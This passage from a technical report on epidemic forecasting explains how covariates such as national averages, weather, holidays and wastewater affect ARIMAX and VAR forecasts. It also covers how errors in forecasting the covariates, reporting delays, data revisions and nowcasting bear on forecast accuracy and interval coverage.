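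Average admissions across the contiguous United States were the most useful covariate, ahead of temperature, the usual seasonal level and admissions in neighboring states. Fitting the model to the logarithm of admissions, then converting the forecasts back, improved the scores more than adding this covariate did. The best model was a single automatically tuned ARIMAX that used both the logarithms and the national average. Averaging the forecasts of 27 or 64 models usually did not help.

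Felix and colleagues picked the best approach using the same seasons they scored it on, so its lead over the others is probably somewhat exaggerated. The ranking of the covariates is more informative. Weather studies usually compare a model that includes temperature to one with no covariate, while this study also compared temperature with data on the epidemic itself.

### Neighbors or the nation?

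Adjacent states might be better predictors because people commute and travel across the border. Thivierge, Rumack and Townes (2024), in *Does spatial information improve influenza forecasting?*, tested this with an earlier dataset, the weekly percentage of doctor visits for influenza-like illness in all 50 states. They trained autoregressive models on five seasons and forecast two weeks ahead during the next four (2015–16 to 2018–19), refitting the models every week.

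Each model used the state's own latest three values. Some versions added the direction of illness in each bordering state in each of the last two weeks, coded as 1 for rising, −1 for falling and 0 for flat. Others added the direction of the US average, and some added both. Thivierge and colleagues used directions instead of levels because states report differently, so 3% in one state may not mean the same as 3% in another.

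In linear and median regressions, online search data and data from neighboring states both improved the forecasts slightly, by about the same amount. In Poisson regressions, which model counts of visits, neither helped on average. Thivierge and colleagues conclude that data from neighboring states are useful mainly because they show the overall trend, rather than because infection spreads across the border. Hawaii has no neighbors, so the researchers assigned it California, Oregon and Washington. Its interval forecasts still improved, but its point forecasts got worse.

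The results for neighbors also varied more between states. One likely reason is that these models have more coefficients to estimate. Missouri borders eight states, so its model needs 16 extra coefficients, while a model using the US average needs two. If the extra predictors carried no information, estimating 16 coefficients from 156 weeks would raise the mean squared error by about 12%, compared with about 1% for two.

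State borders may also be too crude to show how influenza spreads. Thivierge and colleagues give the example of Colorado and Oklahoma, which share a border but whose main cities are far apart. Case counts from neighboring cities or counties might be more useful than these results suggest.

### Why a wider average can help

A state's weekly count varies partly by chance. In a small state, admissions can jump because a few families fall ill together or one hospital reports late, without any change in the epidemic. Averaging across states reduces this variation if it is independent between them. For example, if chance gives weekly growth a standard deviation of 15 percentage points in each of 48 equally sized states, the standard deviation in their average is only about 2 points.

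*Forecastability of infectious disease time series* (2026), as summarized in AMJ's *Infectious Disease Forecastability and Forecasts*, found that US admissions for COVID-19 and influenza were more predictable in larger populations. Forecasts were generally better where admissions were more predictable.

The average is useful for a single state if most of the state's true growth is shared with the rest of the country. Suppose admissions rise by 40% in a small state and by 20% nationally. True growth in the state typically differs from the national rate by 5 points, and chance adds a further 15 points to the reported figure. The best estimate of the state's true growth gives its own departure from the national rate a weight of

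5²/(5² + 15²) = 0.1

The estimate is therefore 20 + 0.1 × 20, or 22%. In a large state where chance adds only 5 points, the weight is 0.5 and the estimate is 30%. An ARIMAX model with the US average as a covariate estimates a similar weighting from past data.

The same reasoning may explain why the COVID-19 indicators were less clearly useful for states than for hospital regions. McDonald and colleagues suggest that counts for whole states are less noisy, so the plain autoregression forecasts them better and leaves less room for improvement.

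A rise in the national average can also be an early sign of a wave that started elsewhere. If influenza begins in the South, the average rises before admissions do in Minnesota. But the average lags behind admissions in the southern states, and it can still be rising when theirs have begun to fall. Thivierge and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 2016–17 season, when information from other states improved the forecasts during the most intense weeks but worsened them just after the peak.

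Assuming that states share a trend does not always improve forecasts. Thivierge and colleagues also fitted one model to all 50 states, with the same coefficients for each, and its forecasts were less accurate than repeating each state's latest value. In Nebraska, adding information from other states consistently made the forecasts worse.

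## What happens when the covariate must itself be forecast?

When the forecast horizon is longer than the covariate's lag, the forecaster must also predict future values of the covariate, and any error in those predictions carries over into the disease forecast. If the error is large enough, the disease forecast would be more accurate without the covariate, even when the covariate's effect is real and precisely estimated.

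### Ex post and ex ante forecasts

An ex ante forecast uses only the information available when the forecaster makes it. An ex post forecast uses the covariate's later observed values, but the forecaster must still fit the model without disease data from the forecast period. *Forecasting with regression*, a section of an online textbook, recommends comparing the two. If the ex post forecasts are accurate and the ex ante ones are not, the error comes from the covariate predictions. If both are inaccurate, the problem is the disease model.

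Several of the tests in earlier sections were ex post, meaning that they used the covariate's actual future values. Yang and Shaman, for instance, gave their COVID-19 models actual future mobility wherever the data existed. Such tests usually overstate how much a covariate helps in practice, because its future values are not known when a real forecast is made.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2016) provide an extreme case in *Time Series Modelling of Syphilis Incidence in China from 2005 to 2012*. They modeled the monthly incidence of primary, secondary, tertiary, latent (symptomless) and congenital syphilis. The covariates for each type were the incidence of other types in the same month. They trained the models on data up to 2011 and predicted 2012 step by step.

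| Type of syphilis | MAPE without covariates, 2012 | MAPE with same-month covariates, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Secondary | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Tertiary | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Latent | 9.6% | 5.6% |
| Congenital | 20.5% | 13.4% |

Three of the errors fell by a third or more, but no health department could have made these predictions in advance. All five counts come from the same surveillance system, so June's primary cases become available at the same time as June's latent cases. A forecast made in May would need predictions of June's covariates, and the models for primary and latent syphilis each use the other's count as a covariate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that same-month covariates may reduce the benefit for prediction.

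Much of the gain probably comes from shared patterns in testing. People avoid clinics around Chinese New Year, and screening programs find several types of syphilis at once, so the counts rise and fall together. Nearly all the correlations were strongest within the same month, whereas disease progression would produce a delay, because secondary syphilis typically appears one to two months after infection. For secondary and tertiary syphilis, adding covariates made the predictions worse even when their true values were used.

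### Covariates with a known future

Public holidays, school terms and the day of the week do not have to be forecast, because the calendar fixes them in advance, so ex post and ex ante forecasts are the same. Abdul Rahman, Thiruchelvam and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation Public Holiday is Factor Affecting Dengue Cases*, tested holidays as a covariate for weekly dengue cases in 12 areas of Malaysia. They reasoned that people travel during holidays and spread the virus to new places, and that the resulting cases appear in the official count two to three weeks later. Their dummy covariate equaled 1 in any week with a public or school holiday. They trained the models on data from 2015 to 2018 and tested them on data from 2019.

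Adding holidays lowered the AIC in three areas (Klang, Sabak Bernam and Sibu) and the 2019 RMSE in three (Gombak, Hulu Langat and Klang). Only Klang improved on both, and its AIC fell by just 0.3 points. Sabak Bernam's AIC fell the most, by 8.3 points, but its RMSE rose by 12%. Holidays made the forecasts worse in nine of the 12 areas, although Abdul Rahman and colleagues conclude that they are significant for predicting dengue.

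The two largest improvements, 17% in Gombak and 16% in Hulu Langat, are hard to attribute to holidays. The AICs imply that the holiday coefficients there were less than one standard error from zero. The forecasts for all of 2019 also seem to have been made at the start of the year. Without seasonal terms, forecasts from most of these ARIMA models soon settle at a nearly constant level, so a small change in that level could alter the error for the whole year. The holiday covariate could also stand in for the missing seasonal terms, since the long school holiday fell at the end of every year.

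### Using a long enough lag

Another way to avoid predicting the covariate is to use a lag at least as long as the horizon. For a forecast h weeks ahead, the analyst can fit

yₜ₊ₕ = β₀ + β₁xₜ + εₜ₊ₕ

and add recent case counts in the same way. Each horizon then has its own equation, and every value on the right-hand side is available at the forecast origin. Johansson and colleagues followed a similar rule in Mexico, where none of their models forecast further ahead than its weather lag.

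This method's equation in effect contains a forecast of the covariate. Suppose temperature affects dengue after two weeks and the forecast is for four weeks ahead. The ideal covariate is the temperature two weeks from now, but the equation uses today's. If weekly temperature anomalies follow a first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.7, the expected anomaly two weeks from now is 0.7², or 49%, of today's. The fitted coefficient will therefore be about half the true effect, and the errors εₜ₊ₕ will include the uncertainty in the temperature forecast.

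*Forecast of Dengue Incidence Using Temperature and Rainfall* (Hii, Zhu and colleagues, 2012) compared lags in Singapore to find how far ahead weather data could support a forecast. *Forecasting Dengue* (2025) fitted separate models for one, three and six months ahead in four Colombian cities and compared them with a model that used only past cases. The relation between weather and dengue varied by city, so a long lag that works in one place may not work in another.

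### Predicting the covariate

If the best lag is shorter than the horizon, the forecaster needs future values of the covariate. The simplest estimate is the average for the time of year. *Long-term prediction intervals with many covariates* (2020) uses this for wind and temperature, because the total effect of the weather over a long period should be close to its average from past years. For a single week, the seasonal average doesn't indicate whether conditions will be unusual, and an ARIMAX model with seasonal terms already accounts for a normal year.

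Weather forecasts can predict departures from normal, but less accurately at longer horizons. *Nonlinear and delayed impacts of climate on dengue risk in Barbados* (2018) shows how a dengue forecast for October could combine climate forecasts with observations. The model uses climate data from the target month and the five months before it. A dengue forecast issued in July has observations for May and June and needs climate forecasts for the other four months. One issued in September needs them only for September and October. Vietnam's dengue forecasting system, described in *Probabilistic seasonal dengue forecasting in Vietnam* (2021), also relies on seasonal climate forecasts.

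If no agency forecasts a covariate, such as search volume, the analyst can forecast it with a separate ARIMA model. Another variable may also help predict it. Dias and colleagues, for example, predicted mobility in Belo Horizonte from lockdown dates.

A scenario assumes the covariate's future values instead of predicting them. A health department might compare expected admissions if restrictions stay in place with those if restrictions end next week. Each result is a conditional forecast, with an interval calculated as if the assumed values were certain. For a policy covariate, the comparison also requires a coefficient that measures the policy's effect on cases. Such a coefficient is hard to obtain when governments tighten rules in response to cases, as in the earlier example.

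### When a predicted covariate does harm

*On the usefulness of macroeconomic forecasts as inputs to forecasting models* (Ashley, 1983) shows that, for several types of model, including a covariate makes the model's forecast worse if the mean squared error of the covariate's forecast exceeds the covariate's variance.

The simplest case has one covariate and no other information. Let yₜ and xₜ be the departures of cases and the covariate from their averages, with

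yₜ = βxₜ + εₜ

where εₜ has variance σ² and xₜ has variance σₓ². If the forecaster leaves the covariate out, the best forecast of yₜ is zero. The error is then βxₜ + εₜ, and its variance is

β²σₓ² + σ²

If the forecaster includes the covariate with a predicted value x̂ₜ, the error is β(xₜ − x̂ₜ) + εₜ. Writing m for the mean squared error of x̂ₜ, the mean squared error of the disease forecast is

β²m + σ²

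Including the covariate helps only if m is smaller than σₓ². A larger β raises both the possible gain and the possible harm, but it doesn't change this condition.

The table shows the result for covariate forecasts of different quality when β is 2, the covariate's variance is 4 and the noise variance is 16. The last column gives the actual coverage of 95% intervals that treat the covariate forecast as the true value.

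| Treatment of the covariate | Error variance of the disease forecast | Actual coverage of "95%" intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 32 | 95% |
| Included, future value known | 16 | 95% |
| Included, m = 1 | 20 | 92% |
| Included, m = 6 | 40 | 78% |

The intervals in the last three rows extend 7.8 cases (1.96 × 4) either side of the forecast because they are calculated from the noise alone. When m is 6, the standard deviation of the errors is actually 6.3 cases, so more than a fifth of outcomes fall outside the interval.

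The derivation assumes that the analyst knows β and the averages, that the effect is linear and stable, and that the noise is unrelated to the covariate and to the errors in its forecast. The coverage figures also assume normally distributed errors. In practice, β must be estimated, which adds error, so a covariate forecast that only just meets the criterion is unlikely to help.

If a forecaster always predicts the covariate's average, m equals σₓ² and including the covariate neither helps nor hurts. The criterion is therefore met only when the covariate's forecast is more accurate than its average. For a covariate that follows an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.7, m for the best possible forecast is 51% of σₓ² one week ahead, 76% at two weeks, 88% at three and 94% at four. The error variance in the example would be 24.2, 28.2, 30.1 and 31.1 at these horizons, compared with 32 without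 the covariate. Having to predict the covariate two weeks ahead removes about three-quarters of the possible gain.

A forecast of a covariate can also be less accurate than the covariate's average. Ashley found that this was often true of macroeconomic forecasts more than a quarter or two ahead. Either the forecasts contained no useful information, or putting them straight into the model was "a luxury that we cannot afford".

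The remedy in the second case is to give the covariate forecast less weight. Suppose the forecast with m = 6 is the true value plus independent noise of variance 6. Multiplying it by 4/(4 + 6), or 0.4, moves it towards the average and reduces m to 2.4. The error variance of the disease forecast then falls from 40 to 25.6, which is better than leaving the covariate out. *Beyond Optimal Forecasting* (2006) shows more generally that the version of a noisy forecast with the lowest mean squared error is one shrunk towards zero. An analyst with an archive of old covariate forecasts can get the same result by estimating the coefficient from those forecasts instead of from the observed values, which in this example would give a coefficient of 0.8 instead of 2.

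### A higher bar for epidemics

Disease models already include the season and recent case counts, so leaving out the covariate adds only about β²v to the mean squared error instead of β²σₓ², where v is again the part of the covariate's variance that those terms don't explain. Including the forecast covariate therefore helps only if m < v, which is stricter than m < σₓ².

For example, if the season and recent counts explain three-quarters of the covariate's variance of 4, the unexplained variance v is 1. Leaving the covariate out then gives an error variance of 4 × 1 + 16 = 20. A covariate forecast with m = 1, which reduced the error variance from 32 to 20 in the simple case, now gives no improvement. This is a particular problem for temperature, because a forecast that correctly predicts a warm July easily meets Ashley's criterion if the analyst uses the variance over the whole year. The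 right comparison is with the variance of July temperatures around their normal value.

The ratio m/σₓ² is also only an estimate when the analyst has few past forecasts. *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (Lin, Chou and Chou, 2011) presents three formal procedures for judging it, one based on the ratio, one on the difference and one on Bayesian methods.

### Observed and predicted weather

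Few disease studies report forecasts with both observed and predicted weather, but an agricultural study provides a clear comparison. Allen (1984), in *A Note on Forecasting with Econometric Models*, modeled cranberry yields in Massachusetts from 1932 to 1979 to help a growers' cooperative decide how many storage bins to lease. The basic model had a time trend and dummy variables for new irrigation and harvesting methods. Allen added monthly temperatures, first as observed and then as predicted one month ahead by a seasonal ARIMA model. The table gives the mean squared error in squared barrels per acre.

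| Temperatures in the model | Observed values | Predicted values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| December | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| February | 49.9 | 60.5 |
| December and February | 48.9 | 62.1 |

Using February's observed temperature lowered the forecast error by 13%, but using a predicted temperature raised it by 6%. An analyst who tested the model only with observed temperatures would have recommended a covariate that made real forecasts worse. Allen advises leaving the weather out in December and adding each month's temperature once it is available.

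The February prediction narrowly met Ashley's criterion, with a mean squared error of 15.7 against a variance of 17.2. This shows that the criterion can rule out a covariate without guaranteeing that one that passes will help. A ratio of 0.91 leaves only about 9% of the possible gain, or less than 1 point out of 7.4 here, and chance can easily reverse so small a gain. According to Allen, Ashley's tests suggest that the benefit is doubtful whenever the ratio is above about 0.7.

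These errors come from the same 48 years that Allen used to estimate the yield models, so they may exaggerate the value of observed weather. Allen reports that forecasts for 1980 to 1983 confirmed the results. The temperature predictions used only past temperatures, and a modern weather forecast a few days ahead would be much more accurate. But forecasting a monthly disease series requires the average temperature of a whole future month, which is much harder to predict.

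In *Climate variation and serotype competition drive dengue outbreak dynamics in Singapore*, the model with climate and virus-type data scored 60% better than the seasonal baseline when it used information up to the target week, but 32% better when it forecast eight weeks ahead. The decline reflects both older case data and the need to approximate the latest covariates, but it is unclear how much each contributed. Rerunning the eight-week forecasts with the observed covariates would separate the two effects.

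### Making the intervals wide enough

Standard ARIMAX software treats the future covariate values the user supplies as exact. Its forecast intervals therefore leave out the uncertainty in predicting the covariates, according to the University of New Mexico slides.

Simulation can include the covariate's uncertainty in the disease forecast's interval. The analyst draws, say, 1,000 possible future paths of the covariate from its forecast distribution, runs the disease model on each path with random noise added, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Learning Interpretable Deep State Space Model for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2021) describes such a procedure for a neural network, where weather forecasts vary between draws and national holidays stay fixed. The same steps work for an ARIMAX model.

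Conformal methods instead set the width of the intervals from the errors of earlier forecasts. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) tests one in a simulation where the covariate follows an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.7. When the model had to forecast the covariate, the intervals widened, especially at long horizons and for a more variable covariate, and maintained their coverage. The earlier forecasts must be ex ante, because errors from forecasts made with observed covariates would again make the intervals too narrow.

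### Forecasting the covariate and the disease together

A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts several series at once, with each depending on its own past and on the past of the others. For weekly hospital admissions hₜ and the amount of virus in wastewater vₜ, a version with one lag is

hₜ = c₁ + a₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁vₜ₋₁ + eₜ

vₜ = c₂ + a₂vₜ₋₁ + b₂hₜ₋₁ + uₜ

A vector autoregression (VAR) needs no separate covariate forecast. The forecaster calculates next week's admissions and wastewater level from this week's values, then uses both results to calculate the following week's. Unlike a transfer function model, a VAR also allows the disease to affect the covariate, as happens when governments respond to rising cases.

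The forecast intervals account for errors in forecasting both series. Suppose a₁ is 0.6, b₁ is 2, a₂ is 0.7 and b₂ is zero, and the variances of eₜ and uₜ are 16 and 1. The forecast for next week uses this week's observed wastewater level, so its error variance is 16. Two weeks ahead, the error is eₜ₊₂ + 0.6eₜ₊₁ + 2uₜ₊₁, with a variance of 16 + 5.8 + 4 = 25.8. If the predicted wastewater level were treated as exact in an ARIMAX model, the 4 would be left out. The model's 95% intervals would then cover the outcome 95% of the time one week ahead, but 93%, 90% and 87% of the time at two, three and four weeks.

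The drawback of a VAR is that the number of coefficients grows quickly as series are added. A VAR with k series and p lags has k(kp + 1) coefficients, so with two lags there are 10 for two series and 55 for five. A VAR therefore suits one or two covariates better than a long list.

### Wastewater and hospital admissions in Virginia

People infected with SARS-CoV-2 shed the virus into sewers whether or not they have symptoms or get tested. *EpiFlow* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) used wastewater measurements of the virus to forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in Virginia's five health regions and the state as a whole, with data from October 2021 to December 2023. The samples came from 36 treatment plants serving about half the population. Thirteen plants sampled twice a week and the others once a week.

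The researchers converted each plant's measurements into an activity level relative to that plant's low point, then took the median for each region. They reduced the noise with a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a low-degree polynomial to a moving window of data, and refiltered the data whenever a new measurement arrived.

They compared an ARIMA model of admissions, an ARIMAX model that added current and past wastewater levels, and a VAR with two lags. For the ARIMAX model, they forecast the wastewater levels and used the predictions as covariates. They refitted every model each week on a short window of recent data, because an analysis of both series had found little benefit in using more than 10 to 16 weeks. The table shows how often the 95% intervals for admissions four weeks ahead contained the observed value. The ARIMAX model and the VAR both used filtered wastewater data.

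| Phase of the epidemic | Forecasts | ARIMA | ARIMAX with predicted wastewater | VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 225 | 56.0% | 43.1% | 72.9% |
| Plateau | 28 | 64.3% | 32.1% | 82.1% |
| Surge | 167 | 43.1% | 43.7% | 65.9% |

Adding predicted wastewater levels to the ARIMA model barely changed coverage in surges and worsened it in the other phases. Adiga and colleagues attribute the weaker results on plateaus partly to the need to forecast wastewater. The VAR had the best coverage in every phase, about 22 percentage points above both alternatives in surges. It also had the lowest WIS in the period after the public health emergency ended in May 2023, so very wide intervals alone do not explain its coverage.

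All three models were still badly overconfident. Across the 420 forecasts, coverage was 51% for ARIMA, 43% for ARIMAX and 71% for the VAR. The short training windows are a more likely cause than errors in predicting wastewater, which can't be the main reason because the ARIMA model doesn't use wastewater. In a 12-week window, the VAR has only ten usable weeks to estimate five coefficients per equation, and the orders of the ARIMA models are chosen from equally little data.

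The 420 forecasts also provide less evidence than 420 independent forecasts would, because they come from about 70 weeks in six places, one of which is the whole state, and four-week forecasts made in successive weeks overlap. The plateau results rest on only 28 forecasts.

It is unclear how much of the VAR's advantage comes from wastewater, because the VAR also differs from the ARIMA model in its lags and handling of trends. A fairer comparison would remove wastewater from the VAR's equation for admissions and keep the same two lags and window, but Adiga and colleagues did not include one. They report that the coefficients on past wastewater increased when admissions were growing, which suggests that the signal contributed something during surges.

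Their rolling Granger tests support the same conclusion. In each window, they tested whether the previous two weeks of wastewater data improved predictions of admissions, and whether past admissions improved predictions of wastewater. They judged significance by repeating the test many times with the predictor series randomly shuffled. During surges, wastewater mostly led admissions by one to two weeks. At other times, the relation weakened, reversed or ran in both directions. One reason may be that wastewater reflects everyone currently infected, while admissions count only new severe cases.

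These tests are less conclusive than they look because repeating them for every week, place and direction will produce some false positives. Shuffling also removes the persistence of the wastewater series, so a chance relation in a short window can appear significant. Even if the lead is real, it covers only one to two weeks, so a four-week forecast still depends mainly on predicted wastewater levels.

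Adiga and colleagues also simulated reporting delays, because wastewater results sometimes arrived one or two weeks late. They changed the VAR to pair the latest admissions with the latest wastewater measurement that would have been available. Both delays made the forecasts worse, but the VAR still had a lower WIS and better coverage than the ARIMA model. A two-week delay would remove most or all of the lead that the Granger tests showed, so at least part of the VAR's advantage probably comes from something else.

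## What happens when the covariate arrives late or is revised?

A covariate is usually less useful in real forecasts than in a test on finished data, because the agency that collects it may publish it late, release incomplete first reports, correct mistakes later, or change how it measures the variable. The table shows how much the first three problems varied in the US COVID-19 data that McDonald and colleagues used in 2020.

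| Data | Usual delay before first publication | Later revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Three measures from insurance claims | 3–5 days | Large but fairly regular |
| Symptom survey | 2 days | Rare |
| Reported cases | 1 day | Frequent and unpredictable |

### The arithmetic of delay

If the newest value of a covariate is two weeks old, a forecast h weeks ahead can use only lags of h + 2 weeks or more. If the covariate leads cases by two weeks, its newest value relates to this week's cases, so it gives no warning of next week's.

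The delay in the case counts matters too. If the covariate leads cases by *L* weeks and arrives *a* weeks late, and the case counts arrive *b* weeks late, the covariate gives information about *L* − *a* + *b* weeks beyond the latest count. If *L* and *a* are both 2 and *b* is 1, the covariate still helps estimate cases in the current week, which has no count yet. Google searches helped with US influenza admissions in the same way, even though they did not lead admissions.

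Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance*, distinguish three kinds of lead. An association lead is a correlation with later cases in past data, a predictive lead improves out-of-sample forecasts, and an operational lead still improves them after allowing for delays and revisions. Many studies establish only an association lead.

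Reporting delays can erase a covariate's lead. Reich, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, found that COVID-19 cases counted by test date correlated most strongly with hospital admissions three days later in Massachusetts and four days later in California. But test-date counts tended to be incomplete for the latest three days in Massachusetts and the latest seven in California, so the lead was gone by the time the counts were reliable. Cases counted by report date were complete sooner but had almost no lead. Even the three- and four-day leads are uncertain, because the correlations were also high at lags of a week in either direction.

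### Incomplete reports and corrections

When some hospitals report late, the newest count is too low, and a growing epidemic can seem to be shrinking. If admissions rise from 1,000 to 1,100 but the first report includes only 75% of the 1,100, it shows 825, an apparent fall of 17.5%.

Counts usually rise as late reports arrive, but percentages can move either way. Suppose 60 of the first 1,000 reported doctor visits are for influenza-like illness, or 6%. If late reports add 20 such visits and 580 others, the figure falls to 5%. *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* (2017) gives an example from one US region in January 2015, where the figure for influenza-like illness was first 6.2%, then revised to 5.6%, and finally to 5.0%.

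Small revisions can also change when an epidemic appears to peak. Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky (2019), in *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts*, looked at the same region and season. In the data as of May 2015, the epidemic peaked in late January at 5.22%. By March 2018, revisions had moved the peak five weeks earlier, to December, at 5.25%. Across the country, revisions changed the first figures by up to 25% in either direction, and most figures were within 5% of their final values after ten weeks.

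*Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (Tang, Rumack and colleagues, 2025) reports that insurance claims data on COVID-19 for August 1, 2021 took more than 180 days to stabilize in most states. Revisions can also differ between diseases in the same country. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the COVID-19 admissions data went through many revisions, while the influenza count for any given date changed at most once.

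Corrections are harder to anticipate than late reports. In October 2020, a spike appeared in reported cases around Charlotte, North Carolina. A major correction on October 19 removed the spike and also changed the earlier data. A forecaster working a few days earlier could not have known how large the correction would be.

### Matching the training data to the forecast

Errors in first reports also affect which coefficient forecasts best. Suppose each unit of a covariate truly adds 5 cases, the covariate's variance is 4, and its first reports contain independent errors with a variance of 1. A regression on first reports then estimates the coefficient as

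5 × 4/(4 + 1) = 4

The estimate is too low because part of the variation in first reports is error, which has no effect on cases. If the forecaster uses this coefficient with new first reports, the extra error variance is

(5 − 4)² × 4 + 4² × 1 = 20

A model trained on corrected data estimates the true coefficient, 5, but it multiplies the error in each first report by 5, which leaves an error variance of 5² × 1 = 25. A model trained on first reports forecasts better, even though its coefficient differs from the true one.

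| Training data | Data used in the forecast | Coefficient | Extra error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Corrected | 5 | 0 |
| First reports | First reports | 4 | 20 |
| Corrected | First reports | 5 | 25 |
| Covariate left out | None | – | 100 |

As with covariates that must be predicted, the training data should match what will be available when the forecast is made. This matters more when the season and recent case counts already explain most of the covariate. If its unexplained variance is only 1, training on corrected data and forecasting with first reports adds 25 to the error variance, the same as leaving the covariate out. Training on first reports gives a coefficient of 2.5 and adds only 12.5.

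Matching the training data to first reports also corrects for reports that are always incomplete by the same proportion. If first reports contain 75% of the true value, applying a coefficient of 5 estimated from complete data to them underestimates the covariate's effect by a quarter. Training on first reports gives a coefficient of 6.67, which offsets the shortfall.

In a file downloaded on one day, nearly all the values are final and only the last few are first reports, so the file does not provide matching training data and the estimated coefficient will be close to 5. The analyst needs an archive of earlier releases to pair each past case count with the covariate value that a forecaster would have had at the time.

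This reasoning assumes that errors in first reports are unrelated to the true values. If an agency's first report is the best possible estimate, nothing in it predicts the later revision, and the coefficient is 5 with either kind of training data.

### Testing with data vintages

A data vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given date. Reinhart and colleagues (2021), in *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators*, describe an archive that stores every value with both the day the events happened and the day the archive issued the figure. A researcher can request the data as of September 28, 2020, and rerun that day's forecast without later corrections.

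A test that uses final data for both training and forecasting overstates how much the covariate helps. In the example, the covariate would appear to remove all 100 units of extra error variance, but in real use it would remove 75 or 80.

McDonald and colleagues ran their COVID-19 forecasts on both vintages and final data. Using final data made the forecasts look up to 10% more accurate, which is large compared with the modest gains from the indicators. It also changed which indicators looked useful. Two of them used insurance claims from different companies to measure the share of doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms. On final data, both improved the forecasts by about the same amount. On vintages, one was still among the most useful indicators at short horizons, while the other, which had larger revisions, barely helped.

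A forecast can benefit from later data corrections even without a covariate, because its autoregressive terms use the latest case counts. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) reanalyzed a Nature paper by Aygün and colleagues on an AI system that writes scientific software. In a retrospective test on US COVID-19 admissions in 2024–25, the system's forecasts had an 11% lower WIS than the CDC's combined forecast. However, the system used final data, while the teams behind the CDC forecast had only the data available at the time. Bracher and Funk grouped the forecasts by how much the latest admissions figure later changed.

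| Later change in the latest figure | Share of state-weeks | WIS compared with the CDC forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | Equal |
| 1–5% | 21% | −8% |
| 5–10% | 20% | −5% |
| 10–25% | 22% | −10% |
| More than 25% | 18% | −31% |

Bracher and Funk attribute virtually the whole gain to the revisions. The gain was still 8% where revisions were only 1–5%, which makes this less certain, but a small percentage can be many patients in a large state. The gain was only 2% in the 61% of state-weeks where the figure changed by no more than ten admissions. A substantially revised version of the system ranked first for all three diseases it forecast in real time in 2025–26, so the problem was in the test and isn't evidence that the approach cannot forecast well.

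Revisions matter less for some targets than for others. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* (Brooks, Farrow and colleagues, 2018) compared forecasts of US influenza-like illness made with real-time and final data over six seasons. For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They were larger for the start and peak of the season, because a model using real-time data could be almost certain the peak had passed before a later revision moved it.

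Testing a covariate with final data usually makes it look more useful than it would be in real time, so if it still doesn't improve forecasts, that is strong evidence against it. Reich and colleagues gave their models final COVID-19 case counts and still found no consistent improvement in forecasts of hospital admissions. In early January 2022, their Massachusetts model that included cases counted by test date predicted 1,559 admissions for January 31. The model without cases predicted 441, and the actual number was 198.

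Without an archive, an analyst can at least imitate the delay. Mellor and colleagues cite a study that dropped the latest four days of wastewater data to allow for laboratory processing. Dropping recent data does not reproduce revisions, but if the size of past revisions is known, the analyst can check whether the results depend on them. *Flusion* (2024), a study of US influenza admissions, repeated its model comparisons after excluding forecasts for which the latest admissions figure was later revised by ten or more, and its main conclusions held.

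### Smoothing that uses the future

Even when a test uses the right data vintages, smoothing can bring in later information, as with the spline fitted to the whole search series earlier, and the effect can be large.

Suppose the weekly changes in a covariate match those in cases exactly, with no lead, and are independent from one week to the next. The covariate's change this week is then uncorrelated with next week's change in cases. Smoothing the covariate with a centered three-week average takes a third of each value from the following week, which raises the correlation to 1/√3, or about 0.58, and makes the covariate appear to have a strong lead. Smoothing the case series this way is at least as harmful, because the "latest" count then includes part of the count to be predicted.

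A trailing average avoids this but adds to the delay. During a steady rise, a seven-day average is three days behind the data and a 21-day average is ten days behind. The settings for any smoother must also come from the training period. Mellor and colleagues cite a study in which changing the settings turned the cross-correlations from negative to positive when the data had a long-term trend.

Filling gaps between measurements causes the same problem. If a laboratory samples wastewater every Monday and the analyst draws a straight line between the readings, Thursday's value depends on the following Monday's. When cases are weekly, Mellor and colleagues recommend converting a daily covariate to weekly values instead of filling in daily case counts.

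### Estimating the missing reports

When the latest value is incomplete, a forecaster could discard it, but this adds a week to the delay. Counting events by report date avoids incomplete counts but blurs recent trends. The forecaster could also nowcast the complete value from the reports that have already arrived.

The simplest nowcast divides the first report by its usual completeness. If 900 admissions have been reported and first reports usually contain 75% of the total, the estimate is 1,200. But if completeness varies between 65% and 85%, the total could be between 1,059 and 1,385, and the forecast should reflect that uncertainty.

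Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle (2026), in *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations*, tested this approach on weekly hospitalizations for severe acute respiratory infections in Germany. The data come from about 70 hospitals that handle around 6% of the country's hospitalizations. First releases contained about 75% of the eventual total, and revisions were mostly negligible after three weeks. The researchers forecast one to four weeks ahead from November 2023 to September 2024, using the data as they stood on each forecast date.

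Their nowcasting model uses the previous 15 weeks to estimate how much each additional week of reporting raises the hospitalization count. For example, if the first releases for those weeks contained 15,000 hospitalizations and the next releases added 3,600, the model adds 24% to the newest figure. It repeats the calculation for later additions. The spread of the nowcast is based on the model's errors in earlier weeks, so the method needs at least 30 weeks of archived releases.

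To pass this uncertainty on to the forecast, Wolffram and colleagues take 39 values from the nowcast distribution for each recent week, from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point. They join the values at the same level into 39 possible versions of recent history, run the forecasting model on each, and average the resulting forecast distributions. The effect on the interval can be large. Suppose the forecast would have a standard deviation of 50 if the latest count were known, each extra hospitalization this week adds 0.8 to next week's forecast, and the nowcast has a standard deviation of 60. The combined standard deviation is

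√(50² + (0.8 × 60)²) = 69

so the 95% interval is about 39% wider. As with predicted covariates, the same steps would work for an incomplete covariate in an ARIMAX model.

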